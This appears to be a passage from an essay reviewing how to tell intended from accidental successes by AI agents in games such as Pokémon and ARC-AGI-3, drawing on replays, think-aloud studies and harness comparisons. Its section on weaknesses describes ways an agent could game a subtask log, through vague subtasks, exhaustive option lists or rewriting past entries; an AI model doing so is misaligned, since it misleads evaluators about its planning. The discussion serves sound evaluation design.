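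Opus 4.5 also provides a good test of the chance correction. To get through a large office building, it needed a card key that was lying on the ground. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that it treated items on the ground as worthless and spent weeks checking and rechecking the building's floors. It rarely saw the key and ignored it when it did, until on one trip it "inexplicably" picked it up. Getting through the building took more than 50,000 reasoning steps.

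If the agent had kept a log, a subtask such as "find the card key" would probably have been open when it picked up the key, so the step would have counted as a match. But the subtask would also have been open on nearly every turn in the building, so the correction would have removed almost all credit for the match. That seems right here, but it would be unfair to an agent that knew where the key was and needed thousands of turns to fight its way there. The expectation the agent wrote just before the pick-up would help distinguish these cases.

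A viewer's comment on the same post describes both kinds of success in one model, Opus 4.6. In a later cave, where the player has to push boulders onto switches, the model sometimes got a boulder onto a switch by trial and error. Occasionally it first noticed that one tile looked different, wrote that this might be a switch, and then pushed the boulder there. The game records the same event in both cases, but only in the second case does a matching statement come before it.

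Later models have done much better. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the closely related *Pokémon Blue* a year earlier with more help from its harness, and GPT-5.1 later completed the longer *Pokémon Crystal* in 9,454 reasoning steps. *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* notes that Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5 featured a vision-only run. These runs show clear progress but are hard to compare, because the harnesses differed and kept changing, and the models already knew a good deal about the games from walkthroughs.

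### Weaknesses and possible remedies

The simplest way to defeat the procedure is to write subtasks so vague that they fit anything, such as "make progress". The chance correction removes the benefit, since a subtask that covers every step will also match every step by chance. But it also removes any credit the agent deserved, so it is better to require a completion condition that names an object and a change. Agents may not write one unprompted, because vague subtasks can work well and are not necessarily a sign of bad planning. *SCOPE* (2025) used subgoals written by a language model to guide an agent through a text game. Replacing them with more precise, hand-designed subgoals improved performance by only about 2 per cent, but performance collapsed when the subgoals no longer corresponded to what the game required.

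An agent can also list every option. If it writes "get the key, try the wall, push the door or press the button", it will probably do one of these. The evaluator could count only the first item as open, or count each of the four items as a quarter of a match. But some lists are sensible plans. In an example from Oota and colleagues, an agent planned to look for a tomato in the fridge or on the countertop, checked the fridge first, and then found the tomato on the countertop. An ordered list with a condition for moving to the next item would preserve this plan without giving credit for everything at once.

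If the agent can edit old entries, it may rewrite a subtask to fit what happened, without any intention to deceive. For example, a model that condenses its notes may turn "reach the corner" into "got the key and reached the corner". The harness should therefore keep a copy that the agent cannot change. The agent should still be free to add new subtasks, because changing a plan often helps. The web agents tested by Aghzal and colleagues completed more subgoals after revising their plans once, even though the new plans looked less like the human ones. The evaluator can also record how many turns passed between writing a subtask and completing it. An agent that writes "get the key" when it is already next to the key may well pick it up on purpose, but the subtask is little evidence that it planned ahead.

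A subtask can be too coarse, like "finish the level", which covers every required step, or too fine, like "move right", which covers almost none. People and models also divide tasks differently, even when both divisions are reasonable. For the same web tasks, human plans averaged 3.0 subgoals and GPT-5-nano's averaged 5.5. For example, a person wrote one step for adding the highest-rated activity to a wish list, while the model wrote one for finding and opening the activity and another for saving it. Aghzal and colleagues found that a formal planning language, in which each step has explicit preconditions and effects, reduced the model's average to 4.4 and brought its plans closer to the human ones. Another remedy is to have the agent write subtasks at two levels, such as "open the door" and, under it, "get the key", and calculate agreement separately for each.

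Having to state a subtask may change how the agent plays, and this is the hardest problem to remove. The log gives the agent less of a hint than an evaluator's question about what opens the door, because it does not mention doors. But it still makes the agent stop and think about its goal, and earlier entries may serve as reminders. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found that repeating the plan every five steps helped their coding agents fix more bugs. When they added a harmless-looking request for a summary of the changes at the end, three of the four models behaved much as before, but DeepSeek-R1 began to produce badly formatted commands and failed in this way on 413 of 497 tasks.

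An evaluator can estimate the effect by running the same levels with and without the log. In a similar comparison by Oota and colleagues, writing a plan first raised the success rate in six combinations of model and task type and lowered it in the other six, never by more than 4.4 percentage points. That is reassuring, but the agents wrote their plans only once, and agents can play differently and still have similar success rates. The evaluator should therefore also compare the routes and the number of moves.

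Another option is to ask a copy of the agent for its subtask and keep the answer out of the original's prompt. The question then cannot affect the play, but the answer may have little to do with the agent's decision. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), a system called Jev had to choose its own action in simple two-player games and, in a separate call, predict the other player's. It predicted correctly in 244 of 270 calls. Yet its own choice was right in 32 per cent of cases when the prediction was correct and 35 per cent when it was wrong, so it apparently made little use of what it could predict. A subtask obtained in a separate call could be just as unrelated to the agent's next move, and even one that the agent writes in its own log may not be its real aim.

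## What analysts found when they read the reasoning behind wins

A reasoning trace is longer and messier than the short subtasks an agent records in a log, and it often includes what the agent believed about the rules when it moved. In May 2026, ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 replays in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions. The models had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent on the benchmark, so the replays mostly show failure. But the analysis describes the reasoning behind two levels that Opus 4.7 won.

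### Comparing the reasoning with a written strategy

The team downloaded the logs of both models' runs on the public games and wrote a strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer. It then had coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with these strategies and look for mistakes. The team then looked for patterns across games, first within each model and then between the two, and a person checked the findings by hand. For the key game, the written strategy would include the rule that the door opens only for a player holding the key. If an agent won in eight perfect moves but wrote that doors open when pushed, its reasoning would contradict the strategy.

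The analysis names three patterns of failure. In the most common, which ARC Prize calls "true local effect, false world model", the model notices what an action does but not what the action is for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture in the top-left corner. By its fourth step, Opus 4.7 knew which action rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another action apply paint. It never combined the two, and it scored zero. In cn04, it had worked out by step 23 that it should rotate a shape and then place it. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was following meaningless signs of progress in the top row. An agent that misunderstands a game in this way may still complete a required step, but probably only while experimenting or aiming at something else.

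Another pattern is "wrong level of abstraction from training data", in which a model mistakes an unfamiliar game for one it knows, such as *Tetris*, *Frogger* or *Sokoban*. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote in its reasoning trace for the game LS20 that "it could be more like 'Breakout'". The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes this line and attributes the model's lack of progress to the assumption that LS20 was *Breakout*. But the line is only a guess, and an analyst would have to find moves that followed from it to show that it caused the loss.

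ARC Prize calls the remaining pattern "solved the level, didn't learn the game", and its two examples are the wins by Opus 4.7.

### Two wins on a first level

The game ka59 has two characters and two outlined targets. Opus 4.7 read this layout correctly but believed that a click teleported the active character. ARC Prize does not say exactly what a click does, but it mentions that the player can switch to the second character. The click probably makes this switch, which is easy to mistake for a teleport because the character that the agent controls is suddenly somewhere else.

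The mistake was harmless on the first level, where Opus acted on its theory and finished in 37 actions. The second level required Opus to push and to match shapes to targets, but by then it had turned its theory into a fixed rule that clicking a target fills it. Opus got stuck clicking targets and did not recover.

This was hard to see from the number of actions Opus took on the first level. Opus scored 2.04 per cent for the whole game, all of it from that level. A game has at least six levels, so the first has at most 1/21 of the weight, or 4.76 per cent. The level score was therefore at least 2.04 / 4.76, or about 0.43, so Opus used at most about 1.5 times as many actions as the human baseline.

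Opus completed the level intentionally, but with a false theory of how the game worked. It was apparently trying to fill the targets and expected its clicks to help. The win was more than an accident, because the same theory would have worked on other levels where a click only needs to switch characters. ARC Prize calls the win a coincidence between a misread action and a forgiving level, which may better describe part of the run. If a click does switch characters, each switch was accidental, because Opus meant to move one character, not take control of another.

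In ar25, by contrast, Opus understood by its fourth step that movement was mirrored, and it used this to win the first level. The win was intended, and Opus's account of the level was adequate. The second level introduced an axis of reflection that the player can move. Opus discovered this at step 227, but then invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip, and never finished the level.

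According to ARC Prize, the first win in each game concealed that the model had missed or misunderstood part of the rules. That describes ka59 well, but in ar25 what Opus learned on the first level was correct. It found the missing part on the second level and failed because it did not retain what it had learned.

The benchmark gave the lower score to the win that showed more understanding. Opus completed one level in each game, but it scored 0.15 per cent on ar25, where it understood the level, which is about a fourteenth of its score on ka59. Any difference in the number of levels between the games could hardly explain so large a gap, so Opus must have used far more actions, relative to the human baseline, on the ar25 level.

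### How much the analysis can support

ARC Prize picked these two runs as examples and did not report how many of the 160 replays fit each pattern, or how many levels the models completed using a false theory. The analysis is good evidence that a model can win with a false theory, but it does not show how often this happens. The replays also come only from the public games, while the two models' official scores come from the semi-private set. ARC Prize released its analysis package, so other researchers could count these cases.

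The judging also has weak points. Codex and Claude Code knew the correct strategy and were asked to find mistakes, so they might treat a passing guess as a firm belief. They also run on models from the same two companies as the players, and might misread a game in the same way. A person checked the findings, but ARC Prize reports no measure of agreement between independent readers. Because the team wrote only one strategy per game, an unusual but correct theory could look like a mistake.

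The comparison between Opus and GPT-5.5 is the least secure part. On ar25, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but also considered *Tetris*, *Frogger*, *Pong* and Tower of Hanoi. On ka59, it identified the targets and the second character but never committed to that reading. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom The Decoder names as the author, concluded that Opus compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing them. But the descriptions of GPT-5.5 come from the special mode in which ARC Prize had it explain its thinking. Having to keep explaining its interpretation probably leads a model to mention more interpretations, so the prompt may account for some of the difference.

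### What the harness discarded

The analysis prompted OpenAI to look at replays of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researchers also saw the model reason at length about each action and make little progress. They attributed much of this to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually discarded its oldest moves.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported the effect of changing two settings. One change kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarised old messages instead of deleting them, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. In a video comparing the two setups, the model solves all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard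 had completed more than the first level.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair because they are available to every user and were not developed for this benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he still ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about its format.

OpenAI's finding does not change what Opus 4.7 wrote and did in the May replays. It does weaken the conclusion that the model itself was to blame, and it probably weakens it more for ar25 than for ka59. The harness kept at most 175,000 characters of conversation. A frame has 64 × 64 cells, so if each cell takes one character, about 42 frames fit. The 37 actions of the first ka59 level would just about fit, so Opus could have looked back at nearly everything it had seen there. In ar25, the observations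 from step 4 would have disappeared long before step 227, and the discovery of the movable axis would have disappeared about forty actions later. Under these conditions, an agent can hardly hold on to a rule unless it keeps writing it down. (This assumes that the limit was the same in May.)

OpenAI did not retest GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and their scores would not necessarily improve to the same degree, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already far stronger under the old harness. Tripling GPT-5.5's score would bring it to only 1.3 per cent, though the real effect could be much larger or smaller. It is even less clear how much the old harness lowered Claude models' scores. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered.

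In March, the AI company Symbolica (2026) ran an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, in its own harness and reported 36.08 per cent on the public games, compared with 0.25 per cent without the harness. The agent won both cn04 and ar25. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion thread that lairv started, Chollet objected that the harness was entirely specific to ARC-AGI-3 and pointed to its prompts, so part of the gain may have come from hints. Even so, the later model's failures on these games do not show a fixed limit on what Claude models could do at the time.

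### Scores since May

In June, models still had a similar problem. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 read the games as objects and systems instead of pictures and succeeded on early levels, but committed to a wrong subgoal. In July, Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* adds that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

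| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

For models before September, the "Standard" column gives the score under the official harness of the time. The higher November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with a provider adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 presumably also used one to reach 97.7 per cent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November Standard scores in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But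 Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Scores from different columns are not comparable. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage put GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning the change of harness. But the improvement within the Standard column is also very large.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Most of the May diagnosis therefore no longer applies to the best models. An agent that regularly carried false theories from one level into the next would waste many actions, and it could not complete nearly every level of games whose later levels build on earlier ones.

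Some of GPT-6 Astra's notes also look like evidence of planning. In the game s5i5, it wrote an ordered list of which mechanisms to extend, retract and shorten, and to what length. If the game then changed as the list specified, those were intended successes. ARC Prize also tried the model in a harness that let it write programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what it observed. That comes close to directly testing whether a step happened as expected, although the model and its tools produced the result together.

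The best scores come from the runs that are hardest to inspect. The adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so nobody outside OpenAI can check it for a harmless false theory like the one in ka59. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent under the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", and such runs may contain little reasoning to read. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes the model's symbolic descriptions of the games but says it is unknown how robust this ability is.

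The May diagnosis might also still apply to weaker models. In the autumn, ARC Prize recorded scores of 5.81 per cent for a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 2.55 per cent for Inkling 2 Small. A more elaborate harness can raise such scores considerably. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-weight Qwen model that scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests its guesses about the rules with short batches of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses. This should help with errors like the teleport theory, since the agent has to test a rule before recording it as confirmed. But Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so the score does not show how much the files contributed.

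### A win before the rule

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) followed an agent's hypotheses through a game much like the invented key game. The study tested eight reasoning models on simple video games that 32 people had learned while in a brain scanner. The models saw the objects only as colour names and positions. After each turn, the harness copied the model's reasoning into the conversation so the model could reread it later.

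In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 received no description of the rules. Before its first move, it wrote more than 12,000 characters, mostly about which object it controlled. After it chose "up", the dark blue object moved from (6, 9) to (6, 8), and the agent concluded that this was the player. The green object was the door and the orange one was the key, but the agent had not identified either. It planned to visit green first because green was 8 moves away and orange was 15.

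At step 17, the agent was at (12, 4), on its way to orange at (17, 4). It later stepped onto green at (8, 2) and won. At step 33, after the win, it wrote for the first time that moving onto green while carrying orange might have completed the level.

If the agent kept moving right, it reached orange after 22 moves. It won 11 moves later, which is exactly the distance from orange to green, so it must have gone straight there. It had probably chosen to go to green, perhaps to see whether anything would happen this time, so the final step was most likely exploratory. The step would count as intended if the agent had predicted when it left orange that green would now end the level, but its tentative explanation after the win makes a definite prediction unlikely. The excerpts in the paper skip the return trip, but readers could check it in the full trace, which Botos and colleagues have released.

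At the start of its second attempt, the agent planned to collect orange first and then go to green. An adequate account would count a win by that route as intended. Later in the run, the agent touched a gold object and died, and it had to revise a belief. It considered that gold might be treasure, then suggested that it was an enemy. The model had taken an idea about the rules from a colour name that was supposed to carry no information.

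The researchers selected this single run, but it has an advantage over the GPT-5.5 descriptions from May because the reasoning comes from the same run as the win. Keeping that reasoning also seems to help the agents play. When Botos and colleagues turned reasoning off and left only observations and actions in the conversation, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18 per cent of levels instead of 65. This is limited support for OpenAI's explanation, because the models lost both their earlier reasoning and the chance to reason before the next move, whereas OpenAI's model could still reason on every turn under the old harness. The smallest model also did no better with reasoning, solving 11 per cent of levels with it and at least 13 per cent without it.

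A model's second win on a level was not always better evidence of intent than its first, because a model could repeat an accidental success by replaying its whole route without identifying which moves mattered. People needed a median of 32 steps to win a level a second time, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Botos and colleagues found that replaying was the main reason the models took longer. Some models went to the door, then to the key and back to the door, even after writing down that they could go to the key first. The habit was weaker in larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models.

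## When a rule first takes effect and when the player recognises it

A careful reader can work out from a single trace, such as the DeepSeek agent's, whether a win came before the player understood the rule. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a think-aloud study that includes a method for doing this across many rules and runs. For each rule, they try to identify when it first took effect and when the player first had it right. Their dataset contains 144 runs by 64 people and 250 by language-model agents, all on the 25 public games.

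### Dating the two moments

Liu and colleagues call a rule of the game a mechanism and write it as

if *C*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = 1, then *x*ₜ₊₁[*V*] = *E*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *x*ₜ is the full state of the game at step *t*, and *a*ₜ is the player's action. The condition *C* equals 1 when the mechanism applies. *V* is the set of variables the mechanism changes, and *E* gives their new values. For the door in the key game, *C* is 1 when the player stands beside the door, holds the key and moves towards the door. *V* contains the player's position and the door's state, and *E* sets the door's state to open and moves the player one cell.

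Two of the researchers wrote the list of mechanisms after inspecting each game's source code. If one event had two effects that a player could use separately, they listed two mechanisms. They left out cosmetic changes and familiar rules that reappeared in a harder layout.

The first trigger is the first action on which a mechanism takes effect. To find it, the team added detectors to the game's code and replayed every run. A detector compares the relevant variables before and after each action and checks whether the mechanism's code ran. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the detectors, and people tested them on replays where the mechanism applied and replays where it did not. In the key game, detectors would report the pick-up on move 3 and the door on move 7 for both of the original runs.

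Recognition is harder to date, and Liu and colleagues accept two kinds of evidence for it. One is a statement that gets the relevant cause, condition, direction, object or goal right. The other is purposeful behaviour, such as a prediction, a test or a plan, followed by an outcome that rules out the remaining explanations. For example, an agent that pushes the door, finds it shut, fetches the key and comes back has ruled out the idea that doors open when pushed, but one that just crosses the key's cell on its way to the door hasn't ruled out any explanation. Liu and colleagues don't count triggering a mechanism by accident, ordinary movement, following a route that the level forces on the player, or completing the level as recognition.

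### Rules recognised before they took effect

The main comparison is between people and three systems built for these games. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model images of the game and lets it look up any past frame. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes the rules it has found as a program, which the harness checks against everything that has happened so far. The agent in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) also writes a program, but it keeps provisional objects and incomplete explanations as guesses it can revise. The table also includes GPT-6 Astra under ARC Prize's two harnesses.

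| Player | Mechanisms with both dates | Recognised before first trigger (%) | Mechanisms with evidence of recognition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,425 of 1,825 | 4.0 | 78.1 |
| VISTA, Claude Opus 5 | 284 of 320 | 11.3 | 92.8 |
| VISTA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 291 of 320 | 9.6 | 93.1 |
| Schema, Claude models | 278 of 320 | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol | 271 of 320 | 9.2 | 87.8 |
| OPINE-World, Claude Opus 4.8 | 247 of 302 | 7.3 | 83.8 |
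| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | 214 of 285 | 9.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 126 of 320 | 5.6 | 41.2 |

People recognised a mechanism before it first triggered in 57 of 1,425 cases, or 4.0 per cent. The three systems did so in 7.3 to 11.3 per cent of cases. In the game TU93, for example, one participant identified a green spot as the goal before action 14 and first reached it on action 23. Cases like this are the best candidates for intended success, because the player correctly identified the rule before it first took effect.

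The low percentages don't mean that players rarely planned. A player may use a rule on purpose many times after its first trigger, but the percentages don't count those uses. Some rules are also almost impossible to predict. A player can't know which object a button moves until they press it, and that press is the first trigger.

Liu and colleagues attribute early recognition to prior knowledge. They found analogies to something outside the game in 37 of the 144 human runs and in 26 of 119 successful runs by the three systems. One agent compared the game LF52 to peg solitaire. Such analogies can also mislead. A participant in BP35 took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the *Mario* games and dropped the idea after trying it.

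On average, people recognised a rule 90.8 actions after it was first triggered, and models with harnesses did so after 24.4 actions. The human gap was almost four times as long, but people also played much longer games. Human runs averaged about 950 actions each, while Han and colleagues report totals that work out at 292 actions per game for Claude Opus 5 and 365 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was therefore about 10 per cent of a run for people, and 7 to 8 per cent for VISTA if its gaps were close to the average for all the harness systems.

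The instructions probably explain much of the difference in length. Liu and colleagues told participants that they cared mainly about detailed explanations, not speed. VISTA's prompt tells the agent to complete the game in as few actions as possible, and to state what it expects before each action and what changed afterwards.

Records like these make recognition easy to date. In Schema, the harness computes the program's prediction before every action and abandons the plan at the first mismatch. In an example from LS20, the program predicts that a key will stay orange, but it turns blue, so the record shows exactly when the program's old account of the game failed. People sometimes marked an insight only with an interjection, and the labeller then had to infer what they had understood from what they did next, so some of their recognition dates may be later than the insight itself.

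### Why a late recognition is not proof of an accident

In 96 per cent of the human cases, the player did not recognise the rule before first triggering it. The purposes of people's actions suggest that not all of these first triggers were accidents. Liu and colleagues found that 47.2 per cent of human actions pursued a goal, 9.1 per cent gathered information and 28.4 per cent did both. For successful model runs, the figures were 57.1, 11.9 and 30.5 per cent.

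A participant in SC25 guessed that a yellow pattern caused teleportation, drew the pattern and arrived where the guess predicted. If that result was the first good evidence that the guess was right, the recognition date would fall after the trigger, even though the participant teleported on purpose. In LF52, another participant said they did not know what some new purple objects were, then clicked on them to find out. If the clicks triggered anything, that would be an exploratory success rather than an accident.

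This second kind of action was more common among people. Of the human actions meant at least partly to gather information, 49.2 per cent tested a hypothesis and 40.6 per cent explored an unfamiliar situation without one. For the models, the figures were 49.0 and 10.7 per cent. Exploration without a hypothesis therefore made up about 15 per cent of all human actions and about 4.5 per cent of all model actions. The models' true figure may be higher, because another 35.5 per cent of their information-gathering actions combined several of these situations.

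To classify the first time a rule takes effect, an evaluator needs to know why the player took the action that triggered it and when the player recognised the rule. The dataset records both using the same action numbers, although Liu and colleagues report the totals separately. The recorded purpose must also say what the action was meant to achieve, because "pursuing a goal" describes both of the original runs of the key game equally well.

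### False beliefs and failed attempts

A player can finish a game while still misunderstanding some of its rules. In the 119 successful model runs, Liu and colleagues counted 593 beliefs that the agents had accepted but that conflicted with the game's actual rules. The agents later corrected 451 of them, leaving 142 with no recorded correction, an average of more than one per completed game. In the 144 human runs, the researchers counted only 15 false beliefs, of which people corrected 11. For example, one participant in CN04 thought that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then found that clicking its white end was enough.

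The uncorrected beliefs resemble Opus 4.7's teleport theory in ka59, and some probably led agents to take required steps. Others may have concerned rules that never mattered, or the agent may have dropped them without saying so. The contrast with people is also exaggerated because, as Liu and colleagues point out, agents write their beliefs in notes and code as explicit claims that a reader can check, while people leave much unsaid. People also admitted more often that they were lost. They said 79 times that they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation, compared with 29 times for the models.

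Failed attempts are often better evidence of an aim than successes, because luck cannot explain why a player was trying. People made 1,002 failed attempts at an explicit goal or subgoal and recovered from 916. The models made 822 and recovered from 728. Both groups averaged about seven failed attempts per run. In LP85, a participant planned to place an orange object and then a yellow one, but moving the yellow object also moved the orange one. The participant changed the order and got both into place. The earlier failure leaves little doubt that the final arrangement was intended, although in a score, it would appear only as wasted moves.

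Liu and colleagues also found 136 actions in which human players entered something they didn't mean to, such as a click just outside a button. The models did this seven times. If such a slip produced a required step, that step would be an accident.

After recognising all the main mechanisms of a level, people needed another 95.1 actions on average to complete it, and models with harnesses needed 49.2. These averages cover a minority of levels (228 of 1,057 for people), because they include only levels with evidence that the player recognised every main mechanism. Players can also drift away from a rule after recognising it. GPT-6 Astra did so for 55 of the 221 mechanisms it had recognised under the Standard harness, but for only 4 of 132 under the Provider Adapter.

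### What the labels can miss

All the human runs in the dataset ended in success, and the model figures for purposes, false beliefs and failed attempts also come from successful runs. The figures therefore leave out people who gave up, who may have had more false beliefs or recognised the rules later.

GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, and it was also one of the players. A person checked samples of its work and found 97 of 100 recognition labels, 30 of 30 triggers and 30 of 30 purposes correct. A sample of 30 with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent. Checking a label is also easier than producing one, since the checker starts with a proposed answer.

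A more basic problem is that recognition can be dated only if there is evidence of it. GPT-6 Astra completed all 25 games with the Provider Adapter and 12 under the Standard harness, yet the researchers found evidence of recognition for 41.2 per cent of mechanisms with the adapter and 77.5 per cent without it. The public record of the adapter run contained less reasoning, but the run surely did not involve less understanding.

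The average gaps also exclude mechanisms without a recognition date, so they leave out the successes in which the player remained most wrong. For example, an agent that opens the door and leaves believing that doors open when pushed never recognises the rule, so it does not lengthen the average gap.

People can also understand something before they can report it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes an experiment in which second-graders solved problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child who sees that the fives cancel can answer at once. Almost 90 per cent of the children began answering too quickly to have done the arithmetic, but still said they had done it. They reported the shortcut only later, so a think-aloud record would have dated their insight too late. The experimenters could have detected it earlier from the answer times, but only because they knew how long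 the arithmetic should take.

### LS20 on the game's engine

Looking closely at one game is another way to find when a rule took effect and when the player recognised it. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, November 2026) compared people with a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, on the game LS20. The player has to reach a goal, which they can enter only if a key in the corner of the screen matches the goal's figure in shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on special floor tiles turns the key or changes its colour or shape.

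The researchers replayed the recorded actions of seven people and four model plays in the game's code, which showed exactly when a player touched a tile and how the key changed. The replays matched the recorded boards completely, except in two of the human recordings. Six of the people completed all seven levels, while the model's plays ended on levels 4, 5, 5 and 6. The table counts contacts with the key-changing tiles for those six people and for the model plays that completed each level.

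| Level | Changes needed | Contacts, people | Contacts, model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 turn | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 1, 5, 5, 9 |
| 2 | 3 turns | 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 26 | 3, 3, 3, 7 |
| 3 | 2 turns, 1 colour | turn 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5; colour 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 | turn 4, 4, 4, 6; colour 1, 1, 1, 3 |
| 4 | 3 colour, 1 shape | exactly as needed in all six | colour 3, 4, 14; shape 1, 2, 7 |
| 5 | 2 shape, 3 colour, 2 turns | colour 3 in all six; shape 2 in five | shape 9, colour 4, turn 19 |

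On level 4, all six people touched each kind of tile exactly as often as necessary, even though the shape tile was new. Six players are unlikely to have done that by accident, so the counts are good evidence that they knew what they needed from the tiles. The model got the count exactly right in only some of its plays. On level 1, it turned the key five times in one play and nine in another because it mistook the match between key and goal for the end of the level. The key has four orientations, so the unnecessary turns added up to one full circle in the first of these plays and two in the second.

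A player may touch a tile again to learn what it does, so extra contacts aren't always mistakes. Human players were sometimes inefficient too, and one needed 475 actions and 26 turns of the key for level 2.

Level 3 introduces the tile that changes the key's colour, and it shows the difference between noticing a mechanism and using it. In all four model plays, the model mentioned the tile at the start, once calling it a "color wheel". But in three of them, it then walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. All seven people stepped on the colour tile before they used the turning tile.

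### A success that fits two accounts

In a separate play of level 1 by an earlier version of the researchers' competition entry, the model stepped on a white plus, which turned the key to match the goal, and the screen flashed. The model concluded that it had collected the plus like a coin. It then planned seven moves to the goal and was able to enter it. Some turns later, it corrected itself and wrote, "the plus was NEVER collected".

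The success could not have corrected the mistake. If collecting the plus had opened the goal, the player would have got in. If the key had to match the goal, the player would also have got in, because the key did match. In terms of Bayes' rule, the odds between the two accounts after the success are

odds before × P(goal opens | collected) / P(goal opens | key matches).

Both probabilities are close to 1, so an agent that favoured the collection account by 3 to 1 before winning should still favour it by 3 to 1 afterwards. By Liu and colleagues' standard, this win would not count as recognition, although the agent predicted it and planned for it.

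Stepping on the plus again would have been a better test. Suppose the key would turn a second time with probability 0.95 if the plus is a turning tile, and 0.05 if the player has already collected it. If the key did turn, the odds would go from 3 to 1 for the collection account to about 6 to 1 against it. Level 2 also distinguishes the two accounts, because the key there needs three turns, so touching the plus once isn't enough.

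One person in the study did step back onto the plus, which turned the key again and undid the match. Across 18 human runs, nine players turned the key again before entering the goal, eight of them at the first opportunity. Only one of four comparable model plays did, and four plays are too few to compare rates. Aioanei and colleagues call this "momentum in inquiry", meaning continued interest in an unexplained event even when the goal is within reach, but they accept that the replays do not establish a motive. The extra turn also delays the player, who needs three more to restore the match.

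Pauses offer some evidence about players who say nothing. After the first turn of the key, 17 of the 18 people paused longer than they typically did after other actions on the level, and the median pause was about three times as long. This suggests that they noticed the change, but not that they understood it. Model replies were slightly longer after the key changed, but reply length isn't closely comparable to a pause.

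Models tend to choose tests that fit their current guess in simpler tasks too. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples. Every model proposed more examples that fitted its guess than contradicted it, and models that proposed more contradicting examples generally found the rule more often. An example that fits a guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower than the guess. Walking to the goal would have refuted the collection account if the goal had stayed shut, but a matching key guaranteed that it would open.

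A success also doesn't test any part of a theory that the player didn't use. In CD82, the paint game, the same Qwen model wrote that completing level 3 had validated its table of how paint pours in each direction. Its winning plan had not included a pour to the left, so the win was no evidence for the table's entry for that direction.

Two readings of the same plays agreed much better on whether the model had stated a rule than on whether it had tested it. Aioanei and colleagues had AI agents read 50 plays that had stopped before completing a level. All 50 contained a stated rule, and the readers judged that the model had properly tested it before relying on it in 11. A second reading of 32 of these plays, made without seeing the first labels, found tests in 21, while the first had found them in 8 of the same 32 (kappa = 0.31). The second reading also counted announced experiments, such as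 pressing a key to see what happens. Both readings found a stated rule in all 32 plays.

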